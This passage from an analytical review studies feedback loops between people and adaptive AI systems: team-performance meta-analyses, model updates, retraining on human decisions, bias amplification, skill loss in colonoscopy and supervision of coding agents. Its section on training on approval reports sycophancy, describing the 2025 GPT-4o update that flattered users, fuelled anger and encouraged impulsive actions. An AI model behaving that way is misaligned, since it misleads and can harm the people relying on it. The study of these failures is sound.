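The value of a pair's convention also depends on what the pair has adapted to. Keeping left works as well as keeping right, so a warehouse gains nothing by letting each pair choose, and a single rule lets any robot replace another. But a machine that adapts to a person's reach, strength and reaction time can raise the best score the pair can achieve. Tsitos and Dagioglou make a similar distinction. Their task needed only well-timed key presses, so borrowed knowledge was unlikely to interfere with a person's own skill, but they warn that it could in tasks with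 continuous movement, such as tilting the tray.

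## Evidence from decision support: experts and models that learn from each other

Researchers in decision support have made hundreds of comparisons between a human-AI team and the better of its two members working alone, but these rarely gave the human or the AI much chance to learn.

### Teams against their better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of individual scores and corrects for small samples. On average, human-AI teams scored 0.64 above people working alone, but 0.23 below the better of the two working alone (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, the −0.23 result puts the average team at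 about the 41st percentile of the better member's scores.

The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The team beat people by 0.46 when people were stronger, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In classifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the team 90. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the team 69.

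In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI, while people who are poor at it overrule too many correct answers. Teams lost 0.27 when they chose between set options and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant, but the gain by itself was not.

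Generative AI has not changed the overall result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a set of AI agents that find new experiments, extract the numbers and update the meta-analysis. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI teams scored 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better of the two working alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. Its confidence interval also overlaps the one from 2024, so teams have not necessarily become less effective. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but other features of those experiments may explain this. The agents can also misread papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

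Medicine shows a similar pattern. Moghaddam and Alipour cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which found that doctors and AI essentially never achieved full complementarity. Results varied strongly with the doctor's expertise and with how doctor and AI worked together. But clinical results are hard to combine because studies define effectiveness inconsistently, as *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues) found in a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025.

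### Thirty cases and no answers

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis to see how much people could have learned during the experiments. Typically, participants had one session and no practice, and were not told the right answers. The median number of cases was 30. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed from case to case.

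Even with feedback, a person can learn little about an AI's reliability from 30 cases. If the AI is right 73 per cent of the time, someone who sees the correct answer to all 30 can estimate its accuracy only to within about 16 percentage points. To learn which kinds of cases it gets wrong, they would have to divide the cases into smaller groups. Without the correct answers, they can only compare the AI's judgement with their own.

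Berger and colleagues found weak evidence that feedback helps. Teams averaged 0.12 above their better member with feedback and 0.17 below without it, but neither figure differed reliably from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, the gap was larger, with teams averaging 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without it. Explanations may help people only if they can find out whether the AI's answer was right. But the positive figure comes from only 24 comparisons, and no experiment assigned feedback at random, so studies with and without feedback may have differed in other ways.

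This kind of feedback teaches the person, not the AI, so even the favourable results concern people learning to use a machine rather than joint learning. The poor averages are not evidence against joint learning either, because hardly any of these experiments tested it.

### Experts and classifiers that exchange feedback

A research group that includes Dov Te'eni and Inbal Yahav has developed a method in which both the expert and the model are meant to learn. An early paper, *The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the problem that experts cannot keep up with the volume of messages on criminal forums, while classifiers often miss the context and cannot explain their decisions. The group's software, Fusion, combines the two.

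*Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (Te'eni, Yahav and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure as a repeated cycle. The expert and the model classify the same kind of text messages and give each other feedback. The expert then revises their idea of what marks out a suspicious message, the model updates its learned representation, and both use the revised version in the next cycle. The team developed Fusion in case studies of two types of forum, one about drug trafficking and the other about hacker attacks, and then ran two experiments that followed human and machine learning over eight cycles.

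In a later study, *Human-AI enhancement of cyber threat intelligence*, two security experts used the method to classify 6,651 messages from a hackers' forum. Detection accuracy and the experts' understanding both improved over time.

Joint learning should improve both sides, but each can also improve without it. A classifier that receives more labelled messages in every cycle will usually improve even if the expert learns nothing, and an expert who reads thousands of hackers' messages will probably understand hackers better even without a classifier. *Socioduality* (2026), a theoretical paper on human-AI interaction, therefore concludes from the work of Te'eni's team only that repeated exchange may change what each side contributes.

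Even when the expert's and the classifier's learning curves both rise, the two may be partly duplicating each other's work. Suppose, for illustration, that detection accuracy is 70 per cent when neither side learns, 78 when only the expert learns, 80 when only the classifier learns and 85 when both do. The interaction measure from the first section is then 85 − 78 − 80 + 70 = −3. Accuracy is highest when both learn, but the joint gain is 3 points smaller than the sum of the separate gains. If each cycle takes an hour of an expert's time, an organisation might reasonably prefer to collect labels and let the classifier learn alone.

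To settle this, a study would have to compare the joint group with two other groups of experts. One would label messages for a classifier without getting any feedback, and the other would get feedback from a classifier that never changes. All three groups would have to read the same number of messages. A final test on new messages, with experts and classifiers working separately, would then show what each had learned.

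### A naming game without a teacher

Most methods for training AI on human judgements treat those judgements as correct. Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, tested a method in which neither the human nor the AI is the authority. It suits tasks where each has evidence the other lacks.

Their 69 participants worked online with a computer agent to sort ten images into up to three groups, named A, B and C. Each image was a circle with a notch. Participants saw the images in shades of grey, so they knew the lightness, size and notch angle but not the colour. The agent received only the lightness and colour. The groups overlapped so much that neither partner could sort the images correctly alone. In each of 200 rounds, one partner proposed a name for an image and the other accepted or rejected it.

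The agent's acceptance rule compares how well the proposed name and the current name fit the agent's own evidence:

probability of accepting = min(1, P(c | proposed name) / P(c | current name))

Here c is the category the agent has privately assigned to the image, and P(c | name) is the proportion of images with that name that are in c. Suppose the agent has classed an image as "reddish", and that 60 per cent of the images named B are reddish but only 20 per cent of those named A. If the current name is A and the person proposes B, the ratio is 3, so the agent always accepts. If the current name is B and the person proposes A, the ratio is a third, so the agent accepts one time in three.

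The agent sometimes accepts a worse-fitting name because the person's proposals carry information that the agent can't see. Suppose the person's evidence favours A, so they propose A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. If the person makes all the proposals, the agent will in the long run use A and B in the ratio 0.7 × 0.2 to 0.3 × 0.6, so it will use A 44 per cent of the time. An agent that always accepted would just repeat the person's view and use A 70 per cent of the time. One that ignored the person and started with no preference between the names would use A 25 per cent of the time. The rule combines both partners' evidence even though neither reveals it. Statisticians use the same rule, called Metropolis-Hastings, to sample from complicated probability distributions.

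This convergence is also unusual because the name keeps changing even once the proportions settle. In this example, it would change after about one proposal in four. A user who wanted a fixed label for each image would have to choose the most frequent name at the end.

Okumura's team compared this agent with two others. One always accepted people's proposals, which was meant to represent ordinary teaching by a human, and the other always rejected them, which was meant to represent learning alone. The team calculated how an observer with both partners' evidence would distribute the names, and measured how closely each partner's names matched that distribution.

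| Average at the end | Acceptance rule (26 people) | Always accepts (20 people) | Always rejects (23 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's match with the combined evidence (0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Person's match with the combined evidence (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Agent's names against the true groups (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Person's sorting against the true groups (same scale) | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

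On the first measure, the agent with the acceptance rule beat the agent that always rejected (p < 0.001), but its advantage over the agent that always accepted was not significant (p = 0.23). None of the differences between the groups of people was significant. People working with the acceptance-rule agent improved their sorting only from 0.44 to 0.49, so most of the measurable benefit was in the agent's performance.

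The comparison with the always-accepting agent is inconclusive. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the advantage at about two thirds of a standard deviation, which would be large enough to matter, but groups of 26 and 20 are too small to measure it well. The condition was also less one-sided than ordinary teaching, because the always-accepting agent still proposed names from its own evidence, and people could adopt them and later propose them back. Information flowed both ways, although only the person filtered it.

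People filtered proposals reasonably well. They accepted about 20 per cent of the proposals that the rule, applied to their own estimated categories, gave no chance of acceptance, and about 85 per cent of those it would certainly have accepted. This suggests that an agent without a filter can do fairly well with an attentive partner. It might fall further behind an agent with a filter if the partner accepted everything, but the experimenters had excluded people who did not follow the instructions, including those who never changed a name or a classification.

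### When a better model makes the team worse

In the naming game, both partners changed a little at a time. Commercial software usually changes all at once, when a company replaces one version with the next. Users who learned when to trust the old version then apply those habits to the new one.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that an update can make the AI more accurate and the team less so, because the new version makes mistakes where users had learned to trust the old one. They proposed a compatibility score for such updates:

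compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

A score of 1 means that the new version makes no new mistakes. For example, a radiologist and a program review 100 scans, 50 routine and 50 complex. The old program gets all the routine scans and 30 of the complex ones right. The radiologist alone gets 80 per cent of each kind right, and has learned to accept the program's answers on routine scans and ignore them on complex ones. Together they get 50 routine and 40 complex scans right, or 90 in total. The table compares three possible updates that each correct some of the old program's mistakes on complex scans.

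| Invented example | Routine scans right | Complex scans right | Program alone | Compatibility | Team with old habits | Team with the best new habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 50 | 30 | 80 | – | 90 | 90 |
| Update A | 43 | 45 | 88 | 0.91 | 83 | 88 |
| Update B | 50 | 38 | 88 | 0.91 | 90 | 90 |
| Update C | 50 | 36 | 86 | 1.00 | 90 | 90 |

Update A gets eight more scans right than the old program, but the team gets seven fewer. The radiologist no longer checks routine scans, so all seven new mistakes go uncorrected. Relearning doesn't fully make up the loss. The radiologist can do no better than accept every answer, which gets 88 scans right, because the program's mistakes are no longer concentrated on the scans that the radiologist reads better than the program does.

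Update B has the same accuracy and compatibility score as A, but B does no harm because all its new mistakes are on complex scans, where the radiologist ignores the program. The score weights all new mistakes equally. Calculating it only for cases where users accept the program's answer would distinguish the updates, with 0.86 for A and 1 for B, but this requires a record of what users do.

Bansal's team found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on three tasks: predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. To address this, they penalize new mistakes during training. If each new mistake counts as λ extra errors, update A's total is 12 + 7λ and update C's is 14, so the developer would choose C once λ exceeds about 0.29. That choice lowers the program's accuracy by two points but avoids a seven-point loss in the team's accuracy. With the same penalty,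 the developer would also reject update B, which is harmless.

How long a bad update does harm depends on the feedback users get. Update A gets 14 per cent of routine scans wrong, so a radiologist who learns the true diagnosis each time has a better than even chance of seeing a mistake within five routine scans. A radiologist who never learns the true diagnosis may keep trusting the program indefinitely. Frequent updates make this worse, because a user may have only just learned one version's weak points when the next arrives.

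*MUSCLE* (2024), by Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, later applied the idea to language models. It counted "negative flips", cases that an old model gets right and its successor gets wrong (Update A has seven), and found them across a range of tasks and updates. Training an additional component for compatibility reduced them by up to 40 per cent in the change from Llama 1 to Llama 2, two generations of Meta's language models. But fewer negative flips help a team only if users had relied on the old model's correct answers in those cases. This is hard to predict with a general-purpose assistant, because people ask it such varied questions that they may never form a clear picture of where it fails.

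### Retraining on decisions the model has influenced

An update can also change what the next update learns. If a hospital retrains its program on radiologists' final reports, and the radiologists wrote those reports after seeing the program's suggestions, some of the program's own output returns to it as training data. *Reciprocal Learning* (2024) gives a general definition of this kind of loop, in which an algorithm repeatedly fits a model to data that depend on the previous fit. (The "reciprocal" relationship here is between the model and its data, so it doesn't require a person who learns.)

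The data that people produce while using a model depend on the model's settings. Retraining picks the settings that best fit the data produced with the current model. A model is at a stable point if its current settings are already the best fit, so that retraining changes nothing. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies these points and distinguishes them from the best model, the one with the lowest error on the data that its own use would produce. Retraining can miss the best model because it evaluates every candidate on data produced with the current one.

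When the data are human decisions, there is a second problem, because the decisions may be wrong. A simple model shows when this matters. Let x be the share of cases that the program gets right. People keep a right answer with probability k and correct a wrong one with probability c. If the retrained program reproduces their decisions exactly, its accuracy becomes

next x = kx + c(1 − x)

and the stable point is x = c / (1 − k + c). Careful experts who spoil 2 per cent of right answers (k = 0.98) and correct 18 per cent of wrong ones (c = 0.18) bring the program to 90 per cent. If it starts at 70, it reaches 74 after one retraining and 77 after two. But if experts correct only 2 per cent of the wrong answers, the stable point is 50 per cent, and a program that starts at 90 gradually declines. Neither sequence involves any change in how skilled the experts are when they work alone.

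Retraining therefore helps as long as people correct more mistakes than they introduce. This becomes harder as the program improves, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers that people could wrongly change. In every 100 cases, a program that is 70 per cent accurate gives 30 wrong answers and 70 right ones, while one that is 95 per cent accurate gives 5 and 95. At 95 per cent accuracy, an expert who wrongly changes 2 per cent of the right answers must correct more than 38 per cent of the wrong ones to improve the program.

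People may also check less once they trust a program. If the careful experts stop checking when accuracy passes 85 per cent, the program reaches about 86 per cent after seven retrainings and stays there, because the experts now return its answers unchanged. When people always agree with the program, any level of accuracy is stable. The retrained program would then match its training data perfectly, so a developer who measured only that match would see no errors.

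The calculation assumes that a retrained program copies every human mistake. A program trained on many experts' decisions can average out their random mistakes and end up better than any one of them, but it can't average out mistakes they share, such as those they all learned from the program. Training on true outcomes would solve this problem where they are available, but they are often incomplete. For example, a bank learns whether a loan was repaid only if it granted the loan, and it may have rejected other applicants on the program's advice.

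Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) tested a similar model with people in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*. In their theory, the process settles when the program alone performs as well as people using it. This can happen at several levels of performance, some of them poor. They had 1,408 participants solve knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. A computer can find the exact solution, so the researchers knew how good each decision was. Participants received suggestions from programs of varying quality.

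At many levels of model quality, people improved on the model's suggestions, so retraining the model on their decisions should have made it better. People would have improved on the suggestions more if they had followed the good ones more consistently. Paying them for better solutions had no detectable benefit. From these results, the researchers estimated that repeated retraining would settle at about 92 per cent of the maximum value, which is fairly good, but a program trained on exact solutions could do better.

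The 92 per cent is an estimate based on how people performed with models of different quality, not a result from a real series of retrainings. It assumes that people would treat the fifth version of a model like a first version of the same quality. Someone who has watched four versions improve may check the fifth less carefully, and the pair's performance would then settle below the estimate. Testing this would require the same people to work with each retrained model in turn, with the exact solutions held back for scoring.

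## Shared errors, flattery and loss of skill

When a person and a machine disagree less each week, they may both be getting better at the task, or they may be picking up each other's mistakes. The two cases look alike from outside because in both, behaviour settles and nobody needs to intervene. A pair can therefore become more stable, meaning it converges and varies little, while its results get worse.

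Shared errors, flattery and loss of skill could each form a closed feedback loop, in which the machine's output changes the person and the person's changed behaviour then changes the machine. Most studies show only one of those steps. Whether the loop closes matters for the comparison with one-way correction, because if only the person changes, a machine that never learns can do the same damage.

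### A small bias that grows

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) trained a model on slightly biased human judgements and then had new people work with it. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second each, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder and half happier, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image classifier trained on these 5,000 answers classified 65 per cent of new sets as more sad, so a bias of 3 percentage points grew to 15. The classifier was also slightly more accurate than the people (66 per cent against 63), so a developer who compared only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

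A classifier trained to match as many labels as possible can exaggerate a bias in those labels. If 53 of 100 labels say "sad" and the pictures give no useful clue, always answering "sad" matches 53 labels, while answering "sad" at random 53 per cent of the time matches only about 50. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the classifier on random labels with a 3-point bias, and it labelled every set of pictures "sad". When they introduced the same bias into otherwise correct labels, the bias stayed at 3 points. The amplification therefore came from bias and noise together.

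Fifty new people then judged sets of faces, saw the classifier's answer to each set and could change their own. Working alone, they had called 49.9 per cent of the sets sad. With the classifier, they called an average of 56.3 per cent sad in their first judgements, which they made before seeing its answer for that set. This share rose from 50.7 per cent in the first block of trials to 61.4 per cent in the last, so they had learned the bias instead of just copying answers.

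Three more groups of 50 helped to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of believing that they came from an AI.

| Whose answers people saw | Whose answers people thought they were | Rise in "more sad" judgements (percentage points) | How often people gave way in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's | An AI's | 6.4 | 33% |
| The classifier's | A person's | 3.9 | 17% |
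| Other people's | An AI's | 2.5 | 32% |
| Other people's | A person's | 0.9 (not significant) | 11% |

People deferred to their partner far more often when they thought it was an AI. But the classifier's answers shifted people's own judgement even when they thought the answers came from a person. Glickman and Sharot suggest that a model's answers contain less random variation than a person's, so any pattern in them is easier to learn.

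In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling from left to right. They worked with simple programs whose errors the experimenters controlled. A program that overestimated by about 25 percentage points raised people's own bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points within 30 trials. Another 50 people worked only with this program for five blocks. Their bias averaged 5 points and grew by about one point per block.

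A program that was always right had the opposite effect, reducing people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In a group of 50 who worked only with the accurate program, average error fell by 3.6 points. People thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was the same.

Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85 per cent of the pictures showed white men. In an experiment with 100 people, those who saw these pictures, three at a time for a second and a half, became more likely to pick a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager (38 per cent of choices, up from 32). The choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns did not change significantly.

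The face experiment covers two steps of a loop, from people to a classifier and from the classifier to other people, but the classifier never learned from the people it had influenced. If a new classifier amplified the last block's bias fivefold again, it would label every set sad, but the amplification depends on how noisy the labels are, so the real figure could be quite different. People working alone also lost a small initial bias within a few blocks, which might slow such a loop. How long the learned bias lasts is unknown. In the experiments with dots and photographs, the machine didn't learn from the participants, so only the participants changed.

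### When the person's knowledge is no longer different

Someone can also get better at a task and become a less useful partner. Moghaddam and Alipour warn that repeated AI advice can erode the unique knowledge that made a person a good complement to the AI. They base this on a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues, *Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?*

Suppose a program gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and a doctor gets 70 right, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both are wrong in only 6 cases, so a team that always picked the right answer when the two disagreed would get 94 right. After a year of reading the program's advice, the doctor improves to 78 right, but both are now wrong in 18 cases, so the team can get at most 82 right. The two also agree on 94 cases instead of 62, which could look like growing expertise on both sides.

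Learning from the same program can also make a group less accurate even when each member improves. If three doctors are each right 70 per cent of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority vote is right 78 per cent of the time. If they all learn from one program until each is right 75 per cent of the time but they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 75 per cent of the time.

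Moghaddam and Alipour classify this loss of skill as people adapting to the AI, because it can happen without any change to the program. It would become a feedback loop if developers then retrained the program on the doctors' decisions.

### Training on approval

People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one, and a machine that learns from their approval will pick up this preference. Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If one of the signals is user approval, training may produce sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the machine testing people's reactions as the one in the steering game did.

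An invented example shows how flattery can appear suddenly. An honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval has a weight of v and quality a weight of 1 − v, the flattering answer gets the higher total when

0.5(1 − v) + 0.9v > 0.9(1 − v) + 0.6v

which is true once v exceeds about 0.57. If v starts at 0.3 and two changes to the training each add 0.15, either change is harmless alone, but together they make flattery the better strategy.

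OpenAI believes something similar happened to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update, completed on 25 April 2025, that made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and also included changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

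OpenAI's standard tests before launch mostly looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch specifically measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. After two days of monitoring, it changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

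This account is reasonable evidence that user approval can change a model for the worse, although OpenAI calls it an early assessment and doesn't compare versions with and without the ratings. It is weaker evidence of a closed loop, because the faulty version was in use for only a few days and OpenAI doesn't report whether the flattery changed how people behaved or what they rated highly afterwards. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

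*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, examined how flattery affects people. According to a summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, it found that sycophantic responses were common across leading models. These responses could make people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, while increasing their trust in the model, their preference for it and their dependence on it. If people who prefer flattering answers also rate them more highly, their ratings would push the next model towards more flattery. Both halves of this loop therefore have some support, but the evidence comes from different people and does not show the whole loop occurring between one person and one model.

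### Memory, long conversations and delusions

A chatbot can adapt to a single user without retraining. The model reads the conversation so far before it writes each response, and with a memory function it may also read notes from previous conversations. If a user wrote last week that a colleague was plotting against them, the chatbot may treat the plot as background information today. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

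Such adaptation could be particularly harmful for people with delusions, which are false beliefs held despite strong evidence against them. For this kind of reason, *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* treats flattery as a psychosocial safety concern as well as a technical fault.

An agreeable chatbot could turn a suspicion into a strong belief. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that colleagues are secretly watching them, and assumes that the chatbot is three times as likely to agree with the idea if it is true. On that assumption, the user should triple the odds each time the chatbot agrees, which raises the probability from 10 per cent to 25, 50, 75 and finally 90 per cent after four conversations. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the idea was true, its agreement is not evidence, and the probability should still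 be 10 per cent. The user has also counted four responses from the same source as four independent opinions.

This calculation assumes that the machine always agrees, but it doesn't require the machine to learn. A feedback loop forms if the user's growing certainty makes the machine agree more readily. This can happen, for example, when the user describes the suspicion as fact and the memory function carries that description into every new conversation.

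Researchers could test separately how the chatbot and the user shift. They could test the chatbot by presenting the same false claim when its memory is empty, after a long conversation about something else, and after a long conversation with someone who believes the claim. The second condition would show whether length alone makes the chatbot more agreeable. They could test how far people shift by themselves by showing them prepared responses that stay the same whatever they write. A case history of someone whose delusion grew over months of chatting could not show whether the chatting made it grow, because a person who is becoming ill may also spend more time with a chatbot.

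### Looking for growths without the AI

Skills can fade when a machine does part of the work. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Many clinics now use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

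Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so doctors continued to do some examinations without it. The detection rate in unassisted examinations fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

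Whether the software seems to help depends on the baseline. With it switched on, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent, which was 2.9 points higher than in unassisted examinations in the same months. It was also 3.1 points lower than in the months before the software arrived, although this difference was not significant after adjustment for other factors. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same problem may affect randomised trials. The average gain from detection software in these trials is 8.1 points, but some of this could come from weaker unassisted work in the comparison groups.

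The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so something else may have caused the decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. They also had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, when they do most of their searching.

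The decline was also very uneven. The detection rate of the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while that of the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent. The two centres with the highest initial rates declined the most, as would be expected if those rates were partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also advises caution about concluding that AI alone made doctors less skilled.

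Three months seems a short time for experts to lose a skill they have practised for decades, so they may have become less vigilant instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which people's eyes moved less when detection software was running, and another in which doctors found less on mammograms when they expected AI support. Vigilance might return within days of switching the software off, whereas a lost skill would take practice to regain. Tracking the same doctors for several weeks without the software would help distinguish lower vigilance from lost skill.

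Neither explanation requires the software to learn from the doctors, so fixed software can weaken its users' skills just as adaptive software can.

### Studies in which skill lasted or improved

Other research on colonoscopy is more encouraging. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (a different Okumura from the one behind the naming game) that followed doctors for three years and compared over 4,700 matched examinations. Detection without the software did not decline. Doctors whose initial detection rate was at least 25 per cent improved, even in unassisted examinations, while the others did not change. The improvement is unlikely to be luck, because chance would tend to pull high initial rates back towards the average. But the study took place at a single centre and included no beginners, and some of the researchers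 had developed the software.

The editorial contrasts these results with the Polish decline, which it says was greatest among less experienced doctors. That misdescribes the Polish study, in which all the doctors were experienced and detection rates fell most at centres where they had been high. The two studies therefore conflict over what happens to doctors who are already good at finding adenomas.

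A review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent and mentions a prospective trial that found neither a loss nor a gain in skill. It says that many of the extra adenomas found with the software are very small, so the choice of measure could affect the result. The Polish team counted adenomas of any size, whereas the trial described in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* counts examinations in which the doctor finds a polyp at least five millimetres across.

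The timing of the help may also matter. In the dot experiment, people had to give their own estimate before they saw the program's, so with the accurate program they practiced on each trial and then saw the right answer. Colonoscopy software marks a growth while the doctor is still searching, which helps the patient but may give the doctor less practice at finding growths alone.

### Supervising coding agents

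Programmers who use coding agents, which write and run code over many steps, must decide how closely to watch them. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people supervise its agent, Claude Code. By default, users must approve every action, but they can let the agent continue without asking.

According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

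These figures do not suggest that experienced users simply stop paying attention. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it, so the rise in interruptions may reflect a different way of supervising. To tell whether supervision has become better or worse, researchers would need to know how many mistakes users missed.

A better agent can leave more mistakes undetected if people check its actions too rarely. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10 per cent of its actions and the user checks 90 per cent of its actions, so that mistakes get through in 1 per cent of actions. If the agent's error rate falls to 4 per cent but the user now checks only half of its actions, mistakes get through in 2 per cent.

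Growing trust is only one possible reason for the change in habits. The Anthropic study notes that people may be adjusting the default settings to their preferences as they get to know the product. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with the agent from the start than those who gave up. A later Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 each, which is too few to follow most individuals as they gain experience.

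The time the agent works without interruption has also increased. The Decoder reports several possible causes, including more trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product. Blockchain News considers trust the likely explanation because the increase was smooth, whereas better models should have caused sudden jumps. But people take time to discover what a new model can do, which would smooth out the jumps. Both the users and the product changed, so they may have influenced each other, but the figures don't show that users' habits changed how the agent behaved.

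Anthropic concludes that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. Even if this is true on average, users could still be checking too little in the few cases where a mistake would be serious.

### When the people who correct have changed too

One-way correction can protect against these failures because it lets someone outside the pair decide what counts as a mistake. In the face experiment, a classifier trained on the true answers instead of people's judgements was 96 per cent accurate and had a bias of only 1 point. The experimenters knew the true answers because they had constructed the sets of faces themselves. In much real work, however, the corrections come from people, many of whom use the system.

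Suppose a company asked the people who had worked with the biased classifier to check it. By the last block, they were calling 61 per cent of the sets sad, while the classifier was calling 65 per cent sad. If they compared it with their own judgements, they would notice a bias of about 4 points, when the true figure was 15. New checkers, who would call close to 50 per cent of the sets sad, would notice nearly all of it. Asking the first group to allow for the classifier's influence might not help much, since people in the dot experiment did not realise how strongly the biased program had affected them.

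The GPT-4o update was a form of outside correction. OpenAI changed the model in response to user ratings, and the users who then tried it out were the people it flattered. Outside correction also ended the episode, when staff restored the previous version after looking at early usage, internal signals and user feedback. The same users can therefore both contribute to the problem and help fix it, since someone may give every agreeable answer a thumbs-up and still complain about a chatbot that agrees with everything. The expert testers had also noticed before launch that something was wrong, so not everyone had come under the model's influence. The problem was that OpenAI trusted the ratings more than the testers.

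Correcting the machine does not restore skills that its users have lost. An update that fixed every error in the colonoscopy software would not restore a doctor's ability to find adenomas without it. If developers used the doctors' reports to train the next version, any growth that both the doctor and the current software had missed would be absent from the training data.

Less supervision also distorts the evidence that developers rely on. If a coding agent makes 100 mistakes a month and its user checks 90 per cent of its work, the developers can learn of 90 mistakes. If the user starts checking only half of the work, they can learn of 50. Reported mistakes fall by 44 per cent even though the agent has not improved.

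## Limiting and checking updates in working systems

A machine that keeps learning from its users can pick up their mistakes, but a fixed one can't adjust to new patients, new equipment or a shifted electrode. One compromise is to let a small part of the machine adapt during use, within limits the designers set in advance, and to change the rest only after someone has tested and approved a new version. The old version stays available in case they need to restore it.

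### A fast part and a slow part

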